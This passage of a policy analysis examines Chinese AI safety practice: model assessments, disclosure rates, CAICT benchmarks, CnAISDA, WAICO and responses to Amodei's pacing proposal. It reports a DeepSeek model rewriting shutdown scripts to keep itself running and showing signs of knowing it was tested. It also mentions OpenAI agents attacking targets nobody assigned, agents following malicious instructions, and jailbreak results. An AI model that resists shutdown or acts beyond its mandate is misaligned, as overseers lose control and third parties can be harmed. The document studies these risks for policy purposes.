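| Tasks the attackers complete | 10 | 20 |

The newer model's safeguards fail half as often, but the attackers complete twice as many tasks. To keep the attackers to 10 completed tasks, the safeguards would have to stop 87.5% of the tasks the model can do.

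DeepSeek V4 Pro's safeguards have improved but still leave serious gaps. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found the model substantially safer than the April version, with less dangerous capability than the best open-weight and proprietary models. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment, but Concordia designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek had no veto over the findings.

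The model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when testers adapted their jailbreaks to its defences. Guardrails, which are extra protections added around a model, improved its resistance by between 18 and 47 points, depending on the area. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without guardrails. A weak model whose protections anyone can remove may therefore do more harm than a stronger one that its developer keeps behind filters.

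Concordia AI also found that the model rewrote shutdown scripts to keep itself running in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. The model often showed signs of recognising that it was being tested in this way, so its behaviour in real use could be better or worse.

### What developers publish and do

Chinese developers have published very little about the safety of particular models. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports on a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to 31 of the models, and only nine of those had results available by launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813.

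The companies may have run tests in private. The 857 releases average about 95 per company, so many were presumably minor versions that few developers anywhere would write up separately. The share for flagship models could be a good deal higher than 3.6%. Still, the nine companies together published only nine sets of results at launch in more than five years, which is a poor record.

That autumn several of them changed course. Tencent published an 81-page system card (a document on a model's abilities, risks and test results) for its Hy4 model, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The card included outside evaluations of frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, carried out security reviews before releasing the parameters of GLM 5.3 in stages. Moonshot reduced the cyber capabilities of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, and Alibaba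 added guardrails to its flagship model and kept a more powerful version closed. Tencent also limited the cybersecurity material in Hy4's training data, according to Chang's *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (2026). ByteDance had a new safety department by October, according to Concordia AI. These five companies and DeepSeek make up six of the nine in the SemiAnalysis count.

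Some of these steps are better evidence than others. Moonshot made its model less capable in one area, Tencent held back training material that would probably have made Hy4 more capable, and Zhipu accepted a slower release. These sacrifices are hard to dismiss as publicity. Alibaba's closed model is more ambiguous, because Chinese laboratory leaders described the company's more closed approach as a business decision in conversations reported in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a set of Asia Society essays (Graylin, Triolo et al., 2026).

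Safety documents that come out after a model's release can help users, and perhaps improve the next model, but readers can't tell from them whether a bad result would have stopped the release. Tencent (2026) announced Hy4's release on 4 November and promised the system card "in the coming days". Concordia published its assessment of DeepSeek's model on 26 November, more than three months after 13 August, the date that "0813" seems to stand for.

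It is hard to judge how much ByteDance's department improves safety without knowing whether it has enough staff to test each major model and the authority to delay a launch. The company already had a Responsible AI team in 2024, which Concordia listed as one of 11 key research groups, so some of the change may be reorganisation.

Shanghai AI Laboratory was ahead of the companies. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), an updated assessment published that February, sets out ways to reduce the risks of deliberate attack and loss of control. But the laboratory's researchers make up a large part of China's safety field, so its openness is a weak guide to what a company with products to sell would do.

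### Tests by a state-linked institute

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, has had an AI safety benchmark since April 2024. In July 2025 it released ratings for 15 open-weight coding models (nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek). It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable", according to *AI Safety in China #24*, an issue of Concordia's newsletter.

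The detailed results are more alarming than a "medium" average suggests. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of their attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs needed no changes to cause real harm. The models refused fewer than 40% of the more advanced prompt attacks and resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes.

These figures come from a single round of tests, so they can't show whether coding models were getting safer. CAICT did report that a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 produced harmful content under attack at a rate that had risen by 200%, according to ChinAI, the newsletter of the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. CAICT did not name the model.

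Ding points out that CAICT keeps most of its results anonymous. Anonymity may persuade companies to take part, but it also prevents customers from avoiding the models that fail. For the 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register their models for tests in June and July, after which it would award certificates and publicise results. A company that expected to do badly could presumably choose not to register.

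CAICT's priorities also differ from those of many foreign testers. In a November 2025 report, it ranked loss of control as a "medium-low" priority because the harm, though it would be very severe, seemed unlikely in the near term. It observed that Chinese tests focus more on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign tests tend to focus on frontier risks and malicious intentions. In a joint test with the company Ant Group, for example, CAICT found that 6% of the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model touched on sensitive categories, and called this a new kind of "content security risk".

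In February 2026 CAICT extended its benchmark to frontier risks, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that by July the authorities had begun work on a safety benchmark that addresses older concerns, including data leaks and hallucinations (confident false statements). Official testing in China now covers more of the dangers that worry the institute network, as well as faults that affect ordinary users and content that matters to the Communist Party.

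### How seriously do Chinese laboratories take safety?

Two Asia Society contributors came back from the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 with quite different impressions. Alvin Wang Graylin concluded that frontier laboratories generally treat safety as compliance. Developers told him that they follow the government's rules and already find them burdensome. He found that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities and that regulators cared mainly about controlling information. Some of the people he spoke to also argued that American chip restrictions leave laboratories with less to spend on testing, so these people had a reason to describe safety work as neglected.

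Paul Triolo thought a network of laboratories, universities and standards bodies was becoming good at evaluation. He also thought Shanghai AI Laboratory increasingly treated safety as an engineering problem throughout a model's development, rather than mainly as content moderation. But he found little public evidence that the laboratory could demand access to other developers' models before release, or that its findings automatically affected regulators' decisions.

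The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Graylin was mostly describing companies and regulators, while Triolo was describing researchers and evaluators. Researchers and evaluators can get better at finding dangers while the companies that build the models remain free to ignore those dangers. The paper counts fit this explanation, since most of the key research groups are at universities.

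Both men were writing before the autumn, when DeepSeek paid for tests of loss of control and Tencent for tests of frontier risks. Those tests count against Graylin's view, but not decisively. A government safety framework published in September had explicitly added loss of control, according to Thorbecke, so the companies may have been responding to a new official concern. Compliance still counts as safety practice if it prevents serious harm, but a company acting only to satisfy officials will probably do only what those officials care about.

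Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, gave a harsher assessment for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He examined models from seven Chinese developers and called them a serious and growing threat to American national security. He argues that governments should judge Chinese models more by what they can already do and less by how far they trail American ones. A model that can help with a cyberattack is dangerous even if an American model would be better at it.

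That argument is sound and consistent with Concordia's rising risk indices, but it does not show that Chinese developers have become less careful. Many of the dangers Remler lists, such as military use, surveillance and foreign dependence on Chinese technology, would remain even if every developer tested its models thoroughly. His most striking evidence on safeguards is that agents built on DeepSeek's models are 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. He wants governments to rely less on such comparisons with American models, and this one does not show whether DeepSeek was improving.

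Remler also argues that China's AI rules are a tool of political control, not about safety "in the Western sense". The rules do require models to reflect "socialist core values", and work to meet that requirement should not count as safety practice. But politics does not easily explain Moonshot's decision to make its own model worse at hacking. Remler wrote in June, before that decision and before the outside tests of Tencent's and DeepSeek's models.

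### How developers in allied countries changed

Some of the improvement in China is part of a worldwide trend. Frontier safety frameworks describe how a developer will test for dangers and respond to them. The number of companies with such frameworks more than doubled in 2025 to at least 12, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). A Chinese company that published its first framework that year would have been keeping up with the industry.

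Compliance motivates American companies too. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached. It also criticises Anthropic for retreating from its commitments to pause development under certain conditions. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also discusses this retreat. Some American companies were therefore weakening their safety commitments during the period when Chinese companies started to publish more.

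The Future of Life Institute, which has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, asked seven outside reviewers to grade nine companies on 37 indicators. The reviewers relied largely on public documents and news reports, along with a survey of the companies. This method favours companies that publish a lot, so a company that tested thoroughly in secret would get a poor grade. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the survey, but neither did xAI or the French company Mistral.

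Chinese and Western AI companies both have weak protections against loss of control. Axios reported that "existential safety", which includes keeping control of very capable systems, was the lowest-scoring category across the industry. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) found that the leaders of Zhipu, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had spoken more openly than others about existential risk, but had not turned their words into quantitative safety plans or credible internal controls. The lack of progress that Concordia found in early 2026 therefore can't be attributed to China's exclusion from allied cooperation without evidence that Chinese models had done worse than the rest.

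Chinese developers seem to be behind in two respects. Their safeguards have been less reliable than those of GPT and Claude, the only model families that scored well on Concordia's jailbreak tests. They also began publishing detailed safety results later, though how much later is uncertain because SemiAnalysis's 3.6% figure covers only Chinese companies and has no American equivalent.

A change in the gap between Chinese and allied developers since the allies began to cooperate could be evidence that exclusion had an effect. The Risk Monitor could eventually measure such a change because it applies the same tests to both groups, but its first report came out about a year after the institute network's first meeting and looked back only one year. Research papers are the only measure here with a baseline from before the network. Their number had already more than doubled by May 2024, six months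 before that meeting, so the network cannot have started the rise.

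## Did exclusion lead China to build its own safety institutions?

Chinese scientists were calling for a counterpart to the foreign AI safety institutes before the institute network first met without China, mainly because they wanted China to take part. The counterpart appeared in February 2025, less than three months after that meeting, and fear of being snubbed may have delayed its creation. Exclusion probably helped WAICO more, the intergovernmental organisation that China started in 2026, though little of what WAICO has announced so far concerns safety.

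### From San Francisco to Paris

China attended the Seoul summit but did not join the statement that led to the network, and it is unclear whether the other governments asked it to. China was also not an official participant in the San Francisco meetings in November 2024, although individual Chinese experts joined some of them, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025). DigiChina is a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy.

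DigiChina suggests that China missed out partly because it had no institute to send. That can't be the whole explanation. Kenya and Australia had no institutes either, and both received invitations, as Elmgren and Guest pointed out that week in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*

Foreign researchers had meanwhile been looking for somebody in China to talk to. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a review by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, searched public sources for government-linked Chinese bodies that did the same work as the American and British institutes. It recommended five:

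- CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, for model evaluations
- Shanghai AI Laboratory for technical research
- TC260, a committee of the national standards body, for standards
- Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance for international cooperation
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), also for international cooperation

In October 2024 the British institute met a sixth body, the new Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which called itself "Beijing-AISI" for short. China therefore had several possible counterparts to the foreign institutes but no official one. Elmgren and Guest warned that foreign institutes would have to guess which bodies had authority and might waste time on the wrong ones.

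The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched on 11 February 2025 at a side event of the AI summit in Paris. The organisers' list of events described it as the Chinese equivalent of an AI safety institute. Its eight members included CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory, BAAI and Tsinghua, but not the Beijing institute that had met the British.

### An association without testers

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) is the fullest account of CnAISDA, based on dozens of interviews and a survey of hundreds of Chinese-language media and party documents. It describes a coalition of existing institutions whose main job is to represent China abroad. In June 2025, CnAISDA did not appear to have its own staff, research teams or budget, whereas the British institute had more than 100 full-time staff.

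CnAISDA does not test models. CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI do, but they were testing models before CnAISDA existed and don't need its permission. According to Singer and colleagues, this arrangement suits the government because it doesn't have to choose among rival institutions and can discuss frontier risks abroad without imposing new requirements on Chinese developers.

Several of the people involved have warned about extreme risks for years. Andrew Yao, the only Turing Award winner in China, told a Shanghai conference in July 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Xue Lan leads Tsinghua's governance institute and advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has briefed the UN Security Council on AI. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, does not appear on the association's website but championed it publicly,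 presenting it in the *South China Morning Post* as China's equivalent of the foreign institutes.

Fu said CnAISDA had government support but did not say which part of the government provided it. Singer and colleagues thought it might be the National Development and Reform Commission, the powerful economic planning agency. This matters for safety because a body close to the planners could influence what companies have to do, while one with only a diplomatic sponsor probably could not.

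The association's public face was plainly meant for foreigners. Its website was only in English, and its name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese. If the association had been trying to change how Chinese companies test their models, it would presumably have had a website in Chinese too.

The document CnAISDA presented in Paris has more substance. It calls for scientific consensus on red lines, and for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". It also proposes shared safety standards, help for developing countries and a central role for the United Nations, with safety institutes organising discussion of common risks. But it addresses its proposals to governments and the "international community", and none of them commits a Chinese developer to do any testing.

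### Did exclusion cause it?

The order of events is the best evidence on this point.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2021 | A science ministry advisory body chaired by Xue Lan calls for AI to remain under human control |
| November 2023 | Britain and the United States announce their institutes at Bletchley, with China in attendance |
| May 2024 | The Seoul signatories agree to build a network, without China |
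| June 2024 | Chinese panellists at BAAI's annual conference welcome the idea of a Chinese institute |
| July 2024 | Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, publicly call for one |
| September 2024 | Zeng Yi shows a slide at the United Nations naming a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" |
| November 2024 | The institute network meets in San Francisco |
| February 2025 | CnAISDA launches in Paris |

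The name on Zeng's slide is a literal translation of the Chinese name that CnAISDA later used. Several groups were competing to become China's institute at the time, so the slide may have shown a rival's plan or an early version of CnAISDA's. Either way, someone had a national body in mind two months before the San Francisco meeting, so the idea cannot have come from there.

Yao and Zhang wanted China to have a safety institute so that it could participate in the growing network. They were responding to the network's existence, and would have had the same reason to want an institute if the allies had invited China from the start. Singer and colleagues similarly found in interviews that the founding of the British and American institutes, at a summit China attended, motivated well-connected Chinese experts to seek a counterpart. Judging by the dates alone, being left out at Seoul could have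 had this effect too, because the panel discussion at BAAI's conference took place only weeks later.

Exclusion may even have slowed China's efforts to build safety institutions. Elmgren and Guest argued that China would have been embarrassed if it had set up a Western-style institute to join a Western-led group and then not been invited. The less likely officials thought an invitation was, the less reason they had to try. This is plausible, but it is based on inference about how Chinese officials would feel, without testimony from any of them.

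Competition between Beijing and Shanghai is a better-supported explanation for the delay. Both cities set up local institutes in 2024 and competed for national status, while websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. A coalition of eight institutions appears to have settled that contest.

China had people ready to run such a body because some of its scientists were already advocating for AI safety. Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic risks since at least the late 2010s, and in 2023 some of them signed international statements on the danger of extinction and the need for coordinated research. They got a political opening in July 2024, when the Communist Party's leadership met and set the goal of a supervision system for AI safety. The official explanation of that goal mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations, so the leadership may not have shared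 the scientists' main concern.

However, the obvious reason the advocates built something they called an AI safety institute is that other countries already had such institutes. The advocates' long history doesn't explain that choice. According to CnAISDA's launch document, other countries have created institutes to speed up "evaluation, research, and standard setting", which closely matches the functions Britain first gave its own. The loose structure also had foreign precedents, since Canada, France and India had spread the role across existing organisations.

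The government's motive was probably different again. Singer and colleagues concluded that its backing came mainly from a wish to take part in global discussions, and DigiChina also interpreted the launch as a bid to join them. Exclusion would have made that wish more urgent but did not create it, since a 2017 national plan had already promised that China would participate actively in the global governance of AI.

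Some Chinese commentators denied that China wanted to join. Just before the San Francisco meeting, Li and Li (2024) wrote in *Can't leave China out of AI*, an article in the state-run *China Daily*, that China was absent from Western coalitions because it had chosen to keep its distance. That claim looks more like a way of saving face, because they end the article by insisting that China must not be excluded from setting global norms, and three months later CnAISDA offered in Paris to work with the institutes.

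The article on the missing institute and the main study of CnAISDA are not independent sources, because Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest co-wrote both. People who built an institution may also exaggerate their own part in it when interviewed, and no known government document gives the reasons for approving CnAISDA. On the available evidence, China would probably have set up an institute of some kind without the exclusion, perhaps sooner. CnAISDA resembles the foreign institutes but has no testing role, which fits imitation better than learning.

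### Who evaluates models in China

China's real testing capacity lies with CnAISDA's members and a few outside bodies. These organisations had begun to specialise by July 2026, according to Paul Triolo's contribution to the Asia Society essays by Graylin and colleagues.

Shanghai AI Laboratory builds most of the technical tools. Its OpenCompass platform runs hundreds of benchmarks on open-weight and proprietary models. Because the laboratory trains large models, its staff know things that are hard to learn from outside, such as how safety training affects a model's other abilities and how test questions leak into training data. At the 2026 World AI Conference, its director, Zhou Bowen, presented a single process for testing a model's capabilities, safety and behaviour as an agent throughout development.

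Researchers in Beijing focus on what the tests should cover and why. Tsinghua's governance institute works on international evaluation standards and cross-border cooperation. Zeng Yi's Beijing institute studies risks from autonomous agents, robots and AI for scientific research, as well as catastrophic and existential risks. It has a benchmark called ForesightSafety Bench.

CAICT and TC260 turn such ideas into tests and standards that companies might have to meet, but some of the ideas can be dropped in the process. IAPS found that an early draft of TC260's technical standard for generative AI mentioned deception by AI systems and the production of biological weapons. When the committee began to adapt the standard into a more authoritative national one, the first draft left out long-term risks.

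Like the American and British institutes, Shanghai AI Laboratory seems to have no legal power to test models before release without the developers' consent. Alibaba or DeepSeek would have good reason to hesitate to give it, because the laboratory has commercial operations and develops its own frontier models. A company that gave it early access would be showing an unreleased product to a competitor, which isn't a problem with a foreign institute that only tests models.

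The Chinese state has power over AI releases but uses it mainly for purposes other than safety. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, runs a registry of algorithms that Elmgren and Guest compare to a licensing system. Since 2023 its rules have also required providers of generative AI to carry out security assessments, which focus on politically sensitive content. China could therefore require tests for biological misuse or loss of control before release without creating a new kind of authority, but the regulator would need to draw on the evaluators' expertise.

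Whether China builds its own safety institutions depends on who has influence. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, written for an American organisation concerned with technological competition, Lee (2026) argues that the main tension in China is between control and speed. Security agencies and the internet regulator want control over information, while the planning agency and the industry ministry want rapid adoption. The government is aiming for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and new smart devices by 2027, and 90% by 2030. The people who study frontier risks appear to have far less authority than either group.

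Lee's best example is a September 2026 essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. Chen listed six categories of AI risk, beginning with political security, including the danger that a convincing fake video of a senior leader could cause unrest. He proposed stronger party leadership, better monitoring and more domestic technology, but not a slowdown in AI development.

The allies' decision to leave China out played little part in the creation of these institutions. CAICT published a framework for AI security in 2018, five years before the first foreign institute was founded, and most of the other Chinese institutions were at work before the allies' network first met. If exclusion has affected them, it would be by limiting what they can learn from foreign colleagues and denying them the political standing they might have gained from membership.

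### WAICO

WAICO is a more direct challenge to Western-led bodies. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, and the UN Secretary-General attended. According to Graylin and colleagues, its 29 founding signatories reportedly include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Serbia, Belarus, Laos, Cuba and Venezuela. No major Western democracy signed, and none of those ten countries belongs to the institute network.

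WAICO's stated purpose is to help developing countries build AI capacity through training and access to computing power and data. The next day, Xi Jinping announced 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries, and cooperation centres with South-East Asian states and the African Union. None of this involves testing frontier models, reporting incidents or setting conditions for release. WAICO's announced activities included almost no safety work, though it could still add some, since it had not yet published a substantive work programme that month.

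Xi gave safety more attention in his speech than the new organisation did. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of expert reactions, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies said the speech was his first known reference to loss of control specifically in connection with AI. She was not sure that he meant what Western safety researchers mean by the term. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group thought Chinese leaders now had more reason to take up such concerns, because their models were close to the frontier and they wanted to look like credible global leaders. These reasons would encourage them to talk about safety whether or not China belonged to the allies' network.

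The emphasis on training may simply reflect what WAICO's members want. The first UN dialogue on AI governance, held in Geneva earlier that month, received more than 1,500 submissions. Most non-government groups ranked safety first, but governments gave priority to building capacity. A country without a frontier developer has more use for computers and trained staff than for a method of testing frontier models.

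Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China described the organisation in the DigiChina collection as a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to get developing countries to rely on Chinese AI. She said she would not believe it was gaining real traction until a broader range of countries had joined. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) also described it as an attempt to counterbalance the United States in shaping global norms. The paper criticised the Chinese and US governments for arguing about who may have AI models and paying too little attention to what the models do.

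WAICO could also be seen as complementary to the United Nations, whose proposed Global Fund for AI would cover many of the same areas. Alvin Wang Graylin thinks WAICO is competitive in its intentions but complementary in what it offers, and recommends that Western countries take part in its technical work or send observers. His assessment seems right for the announced programme, but it would need revisiting if WAICO began to write evaluation standards, since companies might then face two incompatible sets of tests.

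China wanted to lead on AI governance before it was excluded. It published its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, shortly before it went to Bletchley as an invited guest. Exclusion seems to have given it a new way to appeal to other countries. Schaefer argues that WAICO appeals to developing countries because they are wary of following rules made in institutions they did not build, and China can now present itself as another country that the rule-makers left out.

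Russia's membership adds to that appeal for some states and weakens it for others. Russia has no part in the allies' arrangements, and WAICO gives it a place in an international AI body that the allies cannot take away. The benefits to Russia are mostly political, because WAICO's training places are for developing countries and nothing announced so far would require Russian developers to test their models or help them do so. If WAICO later adopts Chinese testing methods, Russia could obtain them there. For now, Russia's presence among the founders probably makes it harder for a European government to justify sending even an observer.

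### Beijing's response to a proposed slowdown

In September 2026 China had an opportunity to comment on a plan for restraint that would eventually include it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, proposed that developers improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He argued for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and because a group of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked targets nobody had told them to attack.

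"Pacing", as he uses the word, does not mean stopping. Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He set out three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators access like that of employees. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
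3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

In the essay, Amodei also warned that a Chinese lead in AI would pose a "grave danger" and called for continued restrictions on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to the Associated Press report *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026). But he accepted that pacing could not become global without China's cooperation.

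Two days later, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered a question about the essay. He said "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). He called for "open and inclusive development". State media were harsher, and one outlet accused Amodei of following a "Cold War playbook".

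Guo is not reported to have said whether frontier development should slow down. "Confrontation" describes the chip restrictions and the warning about a Chinese lead much better than it describes outside evaluators or safety standards. Amodei wrote that pacing would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Beijing had plenty to object to in these terms, because China would be agreeing to slow down while behind, under export controls meant to keep it behind. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) again combined coordination with export controls, summarising the third step as coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

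A Chinese official who was seriously worried about loss of control could have refused those terms. The official would also have had reason to distrust Anthropic, which had argued in an earlier essay that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Chinese scholars had followed the company's thinking closely. A Fudan University analysis of an earlier Anthropic report on a pause noted that a pause would need laboratories in both countries to act together under effective verification. It also traced what it called the company's construction of an "AI safety narrative".

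Better terms might still not have won China over. Beijing made no public counter-offer to slow down on an equal footing, and its adoption targets and Chen Yixin's essay both suggest that it wanted to move quickly. When Xi visited Washington later that month, he said that AI must stay under human control, but neither side agreed to slow anything, according to Lee. President Trump wrote before the talks that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, but he opposed a slowdown himself, so his claim is weak evidence of China's position.

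On 8 September, before Amodei's essay appeared, the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". The Center for American Progress (2026), which reported the remark, argued that the administration should explore pacing in talks with China. Nobody has publicly offered China mutual restraint without the chip controls, so its willingness to accept remains untested. The two governments agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, which suggests that Beijing objected to Amodei's plan but not to all safety cooperation. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, wrote that Beijing wants an equal seat where countries set the standards.

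### Should the institute network admit China?

The first reason to admit China is that a dangerous Chinese model could do harm anywhere, for example by helping someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) argue in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that a broader network would make testing practices more consistent and give the network's work more legitimacy. Kenya's membership brings some of that legitimacy, but it does not affect the models that Chinese companies release.

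Membership might also strengthen the people in China who take frontier risks seriously. Singer and colleagues expect CnAISDA's influence to come from the political standing of its experts and institutions. If Yao and Xue could show ministers that taking these risks seriously had earned China a place in the network, they might find it easier to argue for tests at home. This is speculative, and ministers who care mainly about adoption could just as well accept membership and change nothing.

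The main argument against admission is that some of what the institutes know would help a rival. Adan and colleagues mention techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, which evaluators need but which could also help a developer build more powerful systems. The problem would be greatest with Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is both China's most capable evaluator and a developer of frontier models. American law is another obstacle. The United States has placed BAAI, a member of CnAISDA, on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations named on it, so even routine cooperation with BAAI could need legal advice.

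Politics may be an even greater obstacle. Some American officials reportedly opposed inviting China to Bletchley, and the United States now describes its work in the network partly as a way to counter authoritarian influence. Critics also fear that cooperation would legitimize China's content controls, since China's official tests count politically sensitive answers as a safety problem. If the network works by consensus, China could also delay guidance that the other ten members wanted.

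Adan and colleagues suggested a compromise before the first meeting. China could become an associate member, which would let it join working groups and use some shared resources but not vote. Or the network could leave the government out and admit particular Chinese scientists or institutions as observers. Short, fixed-term projects would limit the damage if cooperation failed. The British hosts set a precedent at Bletchley by inviting Chinese officials to only some sessions.

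The compromise has become easier for the allies since 2024, because the network now publishes its guidance. Letting CAICT comment on a draft of the next manual would show China little beyond what it could read a few months later. Singapore has gone further and worked with BAAI on red-teaming, in which testers attack an AI system to find its weaknesses. So a member of the network can already cooperate with part of CnAISDA without waiting for the others to agree.

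However, China might refuse second-class membership if it wants to be treated as an equal. Full membership could be conditional, most obviously on China giving its evaluators access to frontier models before release. China would then have an incentive to fill the largest gap in its system. But Beijing could fairly reply that the network does not require existing members to test models at all, so the allies would have to accept the same rule.

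## Do safety rules and methods reach China without membership?

Some allied safety rules and methods reach China, although it is not a member of the institute network. A laboratory in Shanghai has tested models with the British institute's software, and Chinese companies have signed promises that closely resemble an international text. The government's main guidance on AI risk now describes models that resist shutdown. But almost all of this is voluntary, and some of the official wording that resembles foreign safety documents comes from Xi Jinping's speeches.

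### Promises by Chinese companies

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, China's government did not join the statement on safety institutes, but the Beijing developer Zhipu was among the first 16 signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories promised to publish plans for managing severe risks and to set thresholds beyond which they would consider a risk intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Other Chinese companies signed later.

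In December 2024 the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, part of the ministry think tank CAICT, released a Chinese set of commitments. Its 17 signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. The Chinese commitments "closely mirror" the Seoul ones, according to AI Frontiers' 2025 commentary *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), the first five cover safety teams, safety testing, data security, infrastructure security and model transparency, and the sixth is to advance research on frontier safety.

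None of those six headings covers thresholds or a promise to stop, the hardest part of the Seoul text to keep. The alliance seems to have taken the parts that companies could accept most easily. That looks more like imitation than learning, though Chinese regulators cared about data security well before Seoul and needed no foreign example for that.

The alliance's commitments reappeared in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, this time with CnAISDA's backing. The sixth promise now included "preventing safety and security risks in frontier fields", but did not define those risks and no longer mentioned agents or robots. A new seventh promise committed companies to take part in international discussions of AI safety.

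It is unclear whether DeepSeek signed again. AI Frontiers called the company "conspicuously absent" from the second round. Concordia AI, using a new CAICT website, reported that five companies had joined the original 17, a list that would still include DeepSeek. Both accounts could be right if the website carried over the first list. The five newcomers, Honor, Vivo, ZTE, Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, mainly make phones, telecoms equipment or security products, so their signatures matter less for frontier safety than DeepSeek's would.

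AI Frontiers reported that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them by the summer of 2025, and that compliance was patchy worldwide. CAICT published short summaries of 43 practices that companies had used to carry out the Chinese commitments, but Concordia AI found the summaries too generic to reveal much about any one company.

In 2026, Zhipu released GLM 5.3 in stages after security reviews, which comes closer to what it promised in Seoul. But the promise was more than two years old by then and was probably not the main cause. Zhipu may have been responding to officials at home, since Concordia AI's September newsletter covered both the release and a warning from China's AI regulator about loss of control and biological risks.

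Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, considers China's willingness to make and keep robust safety commitments "low", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*. For companies, the record up to 2025 supports him, but it does not show that Chinese companies are unusual, since some American ones have also retreated from their pledges.

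### Testing methods and British software

Safety methods have reached China more successfully than safety promises have. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for developers of general-purpose models. It covers identifying risks, setting thresholds, testing models against them, reducing the risks and assigning responsibility for these steps within the company.

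There are two levels of threshold. A red line marks a danger that a model must not reach, and an early-warning indicator is a sign that the model is getting close. The framework covers seven areas:

- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- AI research that a system carries out by itself without adequate control
- strategic deception and scheming, in which a model misleads people in pursuit of its own goals
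- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

The laboratory and Concordia tested 18 leading models, Chinese and foreign, for signs that they had crossed either level. According to AI Frontiers, Chinese evaluators had until then done little work on strategic deception, autonomous AI research or help with weapons of mass destruction. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, took the results as a sign that Chinese evaluations had become more like American and British ones in the risks they study and the methods they use.

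The two-level design also has a Chinese history. Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, had proposed yellow and red lines at the same conference a year earlier, along with a "45-degree law". The name refers to a graph of safety against capability, on which a developer that improves both at the same rate moves along a 45-degree line. Given this history, the framework is not a translation of Western company policies, although it resembles them.

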